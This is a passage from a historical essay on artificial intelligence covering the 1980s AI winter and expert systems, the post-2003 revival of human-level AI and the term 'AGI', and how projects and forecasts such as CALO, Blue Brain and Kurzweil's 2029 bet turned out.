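The fullest early description of an AI winter comes from that conference. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the panel, in which Drew McDermott imagined a collapse five years in the future. Start-ups would fail, funding would disappear, DARPA's vehicles would be unable to drive, and the Japanese government's project would fail. McDermott credited the name "AI Winter" to other people and did not think even a milder version was likely.

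The panel disagreed about how disappointed customers would react. Schank thought large companies were staffing their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to produce little and the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who would then lose faith in the research too. John McDermott expected customers to learn what the technology could do and keep the parts that helped. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would last. He said there was no chance that DARPA would drop speech research again, as it had in the 1970s.

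Haigh thinks the disaster then happened just as Drew McDermott had described it, and much of it did. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research towards high-speed numerical work. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* reports that ordinary workstations from Sun undercut the expensive machines designed for Lisp, AI's main programming language. The Lisp-machine maker Symbolics went bankrupt, and other firms quietly closed their AI groups. Usama Fayyad, who finished a doctorate in AI in 1991, recalled that no company would hire anyone from the field. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

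Other parts of the scenario were too bleak. DARPA's speech research, which the questioner had worried about, went well, and DARPA also funded work at Carnegie Mellon that later helped the developers of driverless cars. Japan's project ran for its full ten years, though it did not produce the promised intelligent computers. Some products survived under plainer names. According to *AI memories*, the expert-system company Neuron Data ended up as a maker of rules software owned by the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac. Haigh adds that AI funding in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

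The renaming of projects had started before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from one of America's 50 largest companies said the firm was trying to drop the term "AI" and replace "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations under control.

### Why databases built an industry and expert systems did not

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and became commercial products at about the same time. Both began as bold academic ideas that many people thought impractical, and both led to impressive prototypes, Turing Awards (the highest honour in computing) and start-ups with close links to universities. But the database company Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world, while the market for expert-system software collapsed.

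Haigh's explanation is that companies bought expert systems to save on experts, then had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. XCON shows how large that job could be. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the system had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. These figures also cast doubt on Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

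XCON became harder to change as its rules accumulated. John McDermott noticed this as early as 1980, when a complete rewrite reduced about 750 rules to 500 while adding new abilities. By 1987 DEC was rewriting XCON again, in a language designed to make maintenance easier. Two years later DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

DEC could probably afford them. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, well below even the lower estimate of what XCON saved. Most other users had less to gain. According to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use and saved $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each. At the same assumed cost, one full-time specialist per system would have used up the entire saving, so DuPont's systems could pay for themselves only if they were simple enough to need little attention.

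Databases needed skilled staff too, but the work differed less from one company to another. When DEC introduced a new disk drive, a clerk could add its price and dimensions to a table without changing how the database worked. For XCON, someone also had to write rules for where the drive could go, what it could connect to and which exceptions applied, and those rules had to work alongside thousands of others. A software vendor could sell the same inference engine to every customer but could not supply the knowledge, which was the most valuable part. Training people to write it was slow. At DEC, according to Polit, it took a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

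### Was it a bubble?

By the forecast test, the boom was a bubble in its promises about products and large projects. The projects did not produce DARPA's vehicle or Japan's intelligent computers. But those promises were not forecasts of human-level AI, so it would be wrong to count the 1980s as a second time that the field as a whole promised it by a certain date and failed.

The funding test gives a clearer result. Corporate spending and public attention rose rapidly and then collapsed in the United States and Britain. Government funding followed this pattern less closely. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes DARPA's Strategic Computing as a ten-year, billion-dollar programme, so the agency's spending on computing continued after its enthusiasm for AI had faded.

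The 1980s probably fail the price test as well, though the evidence is weaker. The bankruptcies show that some investors lost heavily, but not how much investors as a whole paid for AI companies or got back. Some of the losses had little to do with intelligence. Sun's cheaper workstations would have hurt the makers of Lisp machines even if expert systems had been easy to maintain.

The bust is evidence against one route to human-level AI, writing knowledge by hand. If DEC needed dozens of specialists to keep the rules for its own product line up to date, people would have struggled to write and maintain rules for everything an adult knows. Lenat argued that Cyc would eventually learn for itself, but it never learned enough to make the hand-written rules unnecessary. The bust is much weaker evidence against systems that learn from examples, because XCON's costs came from people finding, writing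 and revising its rules.

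## Why did human-level AI return as a stated goal after 2003?

Two groups brought human-level AI back as a stated goal in the early 2000s. One was made up of founders of the field and their contemporaries, who had complained since the 1990s that AI had abandoned its original purpose. The other was a smaller group of less established researchers, who called the goal AGI, published a book about it, and organised a workshop and an annual conference. Neither group could cite a breakthrough, and most of their colleagues were getting good results from specialised methods and saw no reason to change.

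### AI research around 2000

Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. But Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers.

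Researchers who had lost faith in hand-written rules tried other methods, such as Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which store beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first appeared in 1995 and was organized around the idea of an "intelligent agent". An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. An ideal agent picks the action with the best expected result, given what it knows. This standard doesn't refer to people, so improving a delivery schedule counted as AI research.

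Speech recognition provided a strong argument that specialised methods could solve a hard problem without solving intelligence first. Researchers had long argued that a program needs knowledge of the world to make sense of language. Their standard illustration was a pair of sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Without the knowledge that there are fruit flies but no time flies, a program cannot tell that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun phrase in the second. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead calculated from a huge collection of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used those odds to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. By the end of the 1990s, similar methods gave home computers usable dictation.

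By 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had written that nobody talked any more about "replicating the full gamut of human intelligence" and that the field had retreated into "specialized subproblems". Brooks's remedy was to build robots that dealt directly with the physical world, as insects do. A company that Brooks founded with students had sold millions of such robots as vacuum cleaners by the early 2000s.

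### The founders' complaints

Nilsson had expected the field to return to its original goal much sooner. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) claimed that the turn to specialised programs was starting to reverse. He predicted that researchers would again build programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use the specialised ones as tools. His claim was premature. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) told Stanford students that researchers were applying AI's tools in genomics, medicine and business but doing little work towards human-level AI. One slide, credited to Peter Hart, plots AI's progress by the age of the person a machine could imitate. It goes from a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and has question marks instead of a date for a ten-year-old child.

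John McCarthy thought that researchers had changed the definition of AI to suit what they could do. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he argued that slow progress and the demand for useful results had led many of them to let people do part of the machine's job, which was deciding what is relevant. In nearly all AI experiments, a person chose in advance which facts the program would consider. McCarthy called this a "bounded informatic situation", in contrast to ordinary life, where nobody has set such a limit.

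McCarthy's example was an exam question about how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. A program that contained only the physics of air pressure could not grade those answers, and no programmer could list every possible answer in advance.

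In his 1998 lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy added that the narrower definitions held back progress, "especially by students". In the slides for a later talk, McCarthy (2004) doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI, and noted that the researchers themselves didn't claim it was. He estimated the time remaining as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years". He did not expect computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts for Cyc, or bigger neural networks to be enough, and thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. Bigger neural networks have since done far more than his view suggested, although they needed new ideas too.

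In 2003 Wired reported Marvin Minsky as saying that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Unlike the forecast in Life magazine, this remark fits what he published himself. *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004) reported on a two-day meeting in the US Virgin Islands about designs for human-level intelligence. Minsky and his colleagues wrote that building a machine with common sense had once been a principal goal of AI, but that most researchers had "retreated from that ambitious aim". Each had instead developed a technique that handled one class of problem well and almost everything else badly.

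Minsky also blamed the way researchers raised money. In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, his notes for a 2008 talk, he contrasted physics, where exposing a theory's faults can win a Nobel Prize, with AI, where people hid the limitations of their work to keep their investors. He complained in the same notes that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Neural networks, which he had helped to discredit in 1969, could do so reliably within a few years.

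Some working researchers partly agreed with Minsky. Davies (2005), in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*, objected to his slight on the whole field but admitted to growing dissatisfaction with it for the same reason. Others thought the complaint unfair because people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) gives chess as the example. This defends the field's record well, but it doesn't answer Minsky's point that the successes were not adding up to anything general.

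By the end of the decade the goal had a modest place in the journals. Patrick Winston, who had led MIT's AI laboratory until 1997, and Jacob Beal introduced a special issue of four papers on human-level intelligence. In *The New Frontier of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Winston and Beal (2010) wrote that researchers were combining various approaches in search of humanlike breadth, flexibility and resilience.

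The critics agreed that AI lacked breadth and common sense, but they disagreed about the remedy. McCarthy wanted to extend mathematical logic, while Minsky wanted to combine many methods. Both had been prominent throughout the decades when, in their view, the field made too little progress, so their seniority is a better reason to believe that the goal had faded than to believe that either man knew how to reach it.

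### Nilsson's employment test

To make human-level AI a serious goal, researchers needed a way to tell how close they were. The traditional measure was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. In a 2005 article subtitled "Be Serious!", Nilsson proposed replacing it with an "employment test". The tester goes through a list of jobs that people do, decides whether a machine could do each one acceptably, and reports the fraction it could do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal at length.

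Nilsson sampled 22 jobs from the more than 1,500 listed by America's Job Bank, including receptionist, paralegal, computer programmer, proofreader, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

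*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, describes a refinement he made to the test. A job counts if people could automate it, even if they haven't. One reason for this is that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. Another is that a hotel might keep a human receptionist because guests prefer one, even if a machine could do the job. MIRI suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

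Suppose a system takes exams for the 22 sample jobs and passes as a proofreader, paralegal, receptionist and programmer. It scores 4/22, or 18 percent. If an improved version also passes as a geographer and a financial examiner, it scores 6/22, or 27 percent. Both versions would probably fail the Turing test, but the employment test shows the improvement. The score depends on which jobs are listed, though. At least eight of the 22 are mainly manual, so a machine without a body could score at most 14/22, or 64 percent, however intelligent it was. A tester interested only in intellectual work would have to remove those eight, which would raise the improved system's score to 6/14, or 43 percent.

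Machines can also reach the same score in different ways. Suppose one company builds eleven separate programs, each for one job, while another builds a single system that learns eleven jobs from ordinary instruction. Both score 50 percent. If the tester adds a twelfth job, the first company has to write another program, but the second can teach the job to its existing system. Nilsson wanted the second kind of system, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his argument for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do.

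MIRI thought the test slightly unfair, because probably no single person could pass exams for a long list of jobs, so a machine with a full score would be more capable than any individual. But a test with 1,500 tasks is much harder to pass with a clever shortcut than a test with one. In 1976 I. J. Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to ultraintelligence, and engineers then built one that could only play chess. MIRI noted that someone in the 1960s might have said the same about a driverless car, which Google got to work partly by mapping roads in great detail beforehand.

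### Where the name "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, about future technologies and their dangers. Gubrud used it for systems that could rival the human brain and replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation, but the phrase did not catch on.

The term "AGI" arose again independently a few years later, according to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with abilities as broad as a human's or broader. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's article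 only years later, and the two men didn't meet until 2010, although they worked close to each other.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the builders of systems like Deep Blue, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can have minds. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common element psychologists find in people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel conceded that no real system could be completely general.

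Goertzel and Pennachin published the book in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. In the preface, they presented AGI as a neglected engineering project, distinct from both narrow AI and purely theoretical work on the nature of intelligence. They also rejected the phrase "human-level intelligence", arguing that people are much better at some tasks than others and that a machine might be nothing like a person. Their definition of AGI therefore doesn't refer to humans. They reported that serious estimates of when AGI might arrive ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

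### How a community formed

Academic researchers interested in human-level AI met with the AGI group before AGI had its own conference. In October 2004 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium in Virginia, with proceedings published as *Achieving Human-Level Intelligence through Integrated Systems and Research* (2004). Goertzel attended and later discussed it on a mailing list for futurists. In *Ben vs. the AI academics* (2004), he admired one speaker's work on connecting language with vision but regretted that the speaker had recently moved from learning to hand-coding. He thought Minsky's meeting in the Virgin Islands sounded more interesting, though it had produced "no real solutions".

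Goertzel and others then set up their own meetings. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and an annual conference series began at the University of Memphis in 2008. In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap. Adams and colleagues admit that the group soon found it had no clear place to start and no agreement on where the roadmap should lead. The group settled on following a child's mental development from birth to adulthood, with seven test scenarios along the way. They wrote that there were nearly as many AGI designs as researchers, which made results very difficult to compare.

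### Three proposed routes

#### Integrated cognitive architectures

The most popular route was to design a whole mind at once. A *cognitive architecture* specifies what kinds of memory a system has, how it represents facts and goals, and how perception, learning and planning work together. A household robot asked for a cup must recognise one, remember where people keep them, plan a path, and learn from the attempt if the cupboard is empty. Specialists had studied each of these skills separately, and the designers of architectures thought the field still lacked a way to combine them.

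Adams and colleagues adopted a list of twelve requirements from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. The first is that the system must take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Others require it to use large bodies of varied knowledge, reason about its own thinking, and learn continually from experience. Laird and Wray warned that a design which meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest. A team could therefore make steady progress for years on a design that could never meet all twelve.

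Designers disagreed about how complicated a human-level AI should be. In Goertzel's account, Minsky advised making theories of mind as complex as possible until people understood human intelligence, to avoid leaving something out. Goertzel had tried a similar approach at a company called Webmind, but the software became too large to maintain or adjust. He meant his next design, Novamente, to be the simplest one from which all the varied abilities of a mind could emerge.

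#### Hutter's universal agent

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, started from mathematics. He asked what a perfectly intelligent agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its surroundings. His answer was AIXI, a theoretical agent that prefers simple explanations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats its surroundings as the output of an unknown computer program, considers every possible program, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight of 2<sup>−L(*q*)</sup>, where L(*q*) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. For each possible course of action, the agent multiplies the total future reward under each program by that program's weight, adds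 up the results, and picks the action that leads to the highest sum.

Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. A red button earns 1 point if the shorter program is right, a blue button earns 10 points if the longer one is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. If the agent has one press left, red is worth 8/9 ≈ 0.89 points on average and blue 10/9 ≈ 1.11, so it presses blue, although blue will probably earn nothing. If it has many presses left, blue has a further advantage. One press shows which program is right, and the agent can then choose the better button every time.

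Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can check every possible program, and no general method can determine which of them will finish running. Hutter described a limited version that considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. Its computing time still doubles with each extra bit of program length. Allowing programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, would multiply the work by roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. The agent's behaviour also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

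Goertzel and Pennachin valued the theory because it gave an exact definition of general intelligence that did not depend on people, though they did not regard it as a practical design. It also treated learning about an unknown world and acting in it as a single problem, while much of AI studied the two separately.

#### Copying the brain

The third route was to imitate the human brain, the one system known to have human-level intelligence. The most literal version was to scan a brain in fine detail, record how its cells are connected, and simulate the result. In principle, this would require only an accurate copy, not a theory of intelligence. McCarthy thought two approaches should each eventually succeed, imitating the human intellect and studying the problems that the world poses. But he thought imitation would need major advances in psychology and neurophysiology, because scientists couldn't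 observe the brain's workings closely enough.

The amount of data was also daunting. Writing in the magazine Skeptic, Kassan put the number of connections in the human cerebral cortex at about a thousand trillion, and estimated that describing each would take between a kilobyte and a megabyte. That comes to between a million and a billion terabytes for one brain. Kassan added that there was no hope of modelling the brain without a detailed model of how the connections work chemically. This is a strong objection to copying a brain exactly, but it doesn't apply to machines that borrow only the brain's general plan, as artificial neural networks do.

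Some projects combined routes. In Britain, Sloman's *The Architecture of Brain and Mind* proposed joining low-level brain processes and high-level thinking in a working robot. Researchers had discussed the proposal since January 2003.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and the futurists

Many people came to AGI through predictions about the future rather than AI research. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called the result the "singularity" because he thought nobody could foresee what would happen afterwards. The idea built on Good's argument that a capable enough machine could design a better one.

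Kurzweil made the prediction more quantitative, most famously in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he predicted human-level AI by 2029. He estimated the brain's processing power, extended the falling price of computing until an affordable machine had as much, and assumed that brain scans and other research would supply the software in time. The first two steps rest on measurements, though estimates for the brain vary widely. The third is much more speculative, and McCarthy disputed it directly in his slides, where he asked whether AI has a law of steady doubling, as Kurzweil seemed to claim, and answered "No."

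These predictions gave the AGI community readers, volunteers and some donors. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. But a researcher who said "AGI" could sound like a believer in the singularity, and few academics wanted that reputation.

### Why most researchers kept their distance

Most AI researchers had practical reasons to work on something other than human-level AI, though they did not argue that it was impossible. The best reason was that specialisation was working. A speech researcher could measure the error rate every month and see it fall, but nobody could measure progress towards general intelligence that way. Adams and colleagues thought it was practically impossible to measure in detail, because human abilities are so varied.

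Researchers who needed results soon also had to take shortcuts, even if they were committed to AGI. Goertzel admitted that his team had spent a year on a hand-coded language program because a commercial project required one. The team planned to replace it with a program that learned. Academics had no customers, he wrote, but their funders wanted demonstrations. Goertzel thought that needing regular results stops people from going far in a useless direction, but can also greatly slow work on a distant goal.

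AI had also had a bad reputation since the 1980s. Haigh notes that this was one reason even neural-network researchers preferred to call their work machine learning. When the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested. Researchers who avoided the field's name had little reason to adopt its most ambitious goal.

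Some thought that narrow systems could eventually be combined into human-level AI. Alfred Spector, Google's head of research, said that combining Google's knowledge database, language software and neural networks with constant feedback from users would make its systems intelligent. MIRI replied that such a combination would be a "Kludge AI", superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and unable to apply what it learned in one area to another. In 2008, Nilsson had asked his students whether narrow systems would combine in this way and told them they would have to wait and see.

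### Why the goal returned when it did

The founders' dissatisfaction cannot explain the timing by itself, because it was not new. Brooks had described the retreat from the goal in 1991, Nilsson in 1995 and McCarthy by 1998. Some work towards the goal had also continued. Adams and colleagues write that a steady stream of researchers had pursued it since the 1950s, and Cyc was still growing. After 2002, more people stated the goal openly, and they did so in organised groups.

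A general recovery of the field does not explain the return well either, because by Haigh's account conference attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s, several years after the AGI book and the first AGI conference. Faster computers gave Kurzweil's readers a reason to expect human-level AI soon, but they mattered less to the critics. McCarthy denied that another thousandfold increase in speed would be enough, and Minsky complained about missing knowledge and ways of thinking.

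The success of specialised methods probably helped revive the goal. In the 1970s a designer combining vision, speech and planning would have had three components that barely worked. By 2004 usable versions of all three existed, and "integrated systems" was the theme of the AAAI symposium. The following year driverless cars completed a desert race, and an announcement for a talk by McCarthy likened the path to human-level AI to that crossing, "but much harder". US military funding, through a DARPA programme on cognitive systems, also made the ambition more respectable.

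The people who revived the goal also had less to lose. McCarthy and Nilsson had retired from their professorships, and Minsky was in his seventies, so none of them had a career left to protect. Goertzel ran his own company and a small research institute. A young academic who needed grants and a permanent post would have risked much more by announcing a plan to build a thinking machine. This explains who spoke up better than when they did, but together with the improved components it accounts for much of both. In the preface to their book, Goertzel and Pennachin reported a significant rise in academic interest over the three years they spent preparing it. They had a motive to say so, but the meetings and articles of 2004 to 2006 support their claim.

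The revival did not change what most of the field worked on. At an MIT symposium in May 2011, Minsky was still asking why nobody had robots to send into the reactors damaged at Fukushima two months earlier. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that he answered that there had been a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s and "then something went wrong".

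## What came of the projects and dates announced between 2003 and 2011?

None of the best-known projects of these years produced human-level AI. One led to Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. Another grew into a large European brain research programme that missed its most famous goal. Some of the predicted dates have passed without the promised machine, others came with conditions that make them hard to judge, and the two most often quoted have not yet arrived.

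### From DARPA's assistant to Siri

In 2003 DARPA began a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, the Californian institute that had built Shakey, received an initial $22 million for one part of it, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. The programme as a whole lasted five years, cost $150 million and brought together more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes the goal as an assistant that could reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and respond robustly to surprise.

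According to HuffPost, CALO was meant to be a helper on an office PC that would watch how its user worked and learn which people, projects and topics mattered to her. If that had worked, nobody would have had to write rules for each office by hand, the expense that caused most expert systems to fail. One of the lead researchers called CALO "by any measure, the largest AI program in history". Its budget was much smaller than that of DARPA's own Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s, though that programme also paid for a lot of computer hardware.

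SRI spun off a company called Siri in 2007. It raised $24 million in two rounds, Apple bought it in April 2010, and the assistant appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. SRI's *Siri* says the technology came from CALO and from joint work with EPFL, a Swiss university. HuffPost makes a weaker claim, that CALO was the inspiration and model for Siri, though producing it was not the project's mission. The weaker claim fits better with what customers got. Siri could set an alarm or send a message by voice command, but it did not study its owner's job and gradually learn to help with it. DARPA's money had helped create a popular narrow product, but the general learner the agency had asked for still did not exist.

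### Novamente, OpenCog and Numenta

Goertzel's Novamente was tiny by comparison. Goertzel (2007) said in a talk that it had been a spare-time project since 2001, had only just acquired three full-time staff, and was perhaps 40 percent complete. The program controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world built on a video-game engine, and a human teacher controlled another. The plan was to raise an "artificial baby" that would learn everything from its own experience. So far, the lessons had consisted of fetch and tests of whether the program remembered an object after the teacher hid it. Parts of the software earned money in consulting work for the US National Institutes of Health and Army intelligence. Those customers needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns or analysing language, and none would pay for a system that could understand itself.

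In the same talk, Goertzel said it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and that even Microsoft couldn't say how long its next version of Windows would take. He then proposed 2020, which he said had "a nice ring to it". He said powerful AGI "could quite possibly be achieved" by then if someone funded a concerted effort. With Novamente, he said, it might take five years, "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He expected the slower route of emulating the brain to take until around 2040.

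The two earlier dates are hard to score. Goertzel said that nobody was making a concerted effort in 2007, and Novamente never got the money he had in mind. Companies spent heavily on AGI in the years before 2020, but mostly on neural networks rather than designs like his. The phrase "could quite possibly" also fits almost any outcome. In 2008 he turned much of the work into OpenCog, an open-source project that other researchers could join, and he was still pursuing AGI long after both dates. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) wrote of human-level thinking in machines that "we're not there yet".

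Peter Voss, who also ran a company trying to build AGI, was convinced that it would happen "in less than ten years" (Voss, 2006), and said his company's own projections were three to six years. He thought no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He attached no conditions to this forecast, and it had failed by 2016.

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, based his ideas on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, he argued that the whole neocortex works in basically the same way, by storing sequences of patterns and predicting what comes next. In 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to turn the theory into software. Its products found a narrow use in spotting unusual readings in streams of data, such as those from computer servers. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, recommended the book to newcomers in the comments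 on a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), but added that there wasn't "anything very original" in it and that its merit was to introduce these ideas outside neuroscience.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a working model of brain tissue, cell by cell. His group had spent years cataloguing the neurons in a small piece of rodent neocortex, recording their shapes, their positions and the rules by which they connect. They made three-dimensional digital models of the cells and packed them together so that their branches crossed in millions of places, where connections could form. They used equations to describe how each neuron fires and passes on a signal. Simulating one neuron took about as much computing power as a laptop has, so the group ran its model of 10,000 neurons on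 an IBM supercomputer.

In July 2009 Markram told a TED conference audience, in *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, that it is "not impossible to build a brain" and that "We can do it within 10 years". He promised that if his team succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to the audience. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* gives the phrase as "a human brain". Markram didn't say "human" in that sentence, but he had opened the talk by calling a model of the human brain his mission, so the change doesn't misrepresent him.

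In the same talk, Markram said that the human neocortex contains about a million modules like the one his group had simulated. At 10,000 neurons per module and one laptop per neuron, simulating all of them would take the equivalent of 10 billion laptops, a million times what he had. The fastest supercomputers were then improving about a thousandfold per decade, so after ten years he would still have been short by a factor of a thousand unless he found a way to simulate a neuron with much less computation. He also mentioned that nobody had trained the simulated tissue to do anything. Even a perfect copy of a brain's general wiring would have had to learn to speak.

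Markram's ten-year deadline passed in July 2019, and *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he had not met it. This is the clearest failure among the famous forecasts of the period, because he gave a date, a product and a way to check.

By then his idea had grown into a much larger programme, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. It was promised €1 billion and eventually received €607 million, €406 million of it from the European Union. The project's *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) counts more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries. It soon ran into trouble, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014 Markram and two fellow executives cut a large part of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of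 protest, and in February 2015 the board replaced the three executives with a larger group.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built digital models of individual patients' brains, which French hospitals were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. One of its most detailed maps, of part of the hippocampus, contains about 5 million neurons, while a human brain has roughly 17,000 times as many.

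Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, complained that he saw only "bits of the brain", but an independent panel working for the European Commission reached a strongly positive conclusion about the project's contribution to neuroscience, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. EBRAINS is the project's successor and had good reason to publicise that conclusion, but the panel's verdict is compatible with the missed goal, since useful maps of the brain don't require a simulation of it. The Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubted that the project would have got its money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the forecast helped secure the funding in 2013, six years before anyone could check it.

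### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, which the loser's side would pay to a charity. Kapor defends the proposition that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test" (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). In his 2005 book, as AI Impacts quotes it, Kurzweil expects a computer to pass "by the end of the 2020s".

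Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations a second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. For the software, he was counting on brain scans, which would eventually be made by scanners the size of blood cells. He predicted that the resulting machine would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. Kapor replied that most of what people know comes from living in a body and never gets written down. He argued that a machine that had scanned a library would be an idiot savant at best, and that a competent judge would soon expose it.

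Kapor seems to have underestimated how much a machine can learn from text. Large language models learn mainly by reading, yet they can discuss physical and emotional life far more convincingly than he expected. Kurzweil correctly expected machines to learn by reading, but he wrongly thought that this would first require a detailed scan of the brain. Models have already fooled judges in short conversations, but the bet has stricter rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*. The bet is not yet due, and in September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by his date of 2029, as ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

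Legg's forecast has to be scored differently because it is a spread of probabilities. He wrote in December 2009 that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his average was 2028 because he thought AGI could arrive much later than 2025 but not much earlier. He was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

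The year Legg considered most likely has passed, and he does not think that AGI arrived in it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he later estimated a 50 percent chance, by 2028, of an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people do. But his 2009 forecast has not failed, because in 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 percent, which left about an even chance that it would not have arrived by now. The serious test comes at the end of 2036. If he split the 10 percent outside his range evenly between the two ends, he gave only a 5 percent chance to a later arrival. He also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it happened, so even an arrival may not settle the matter.

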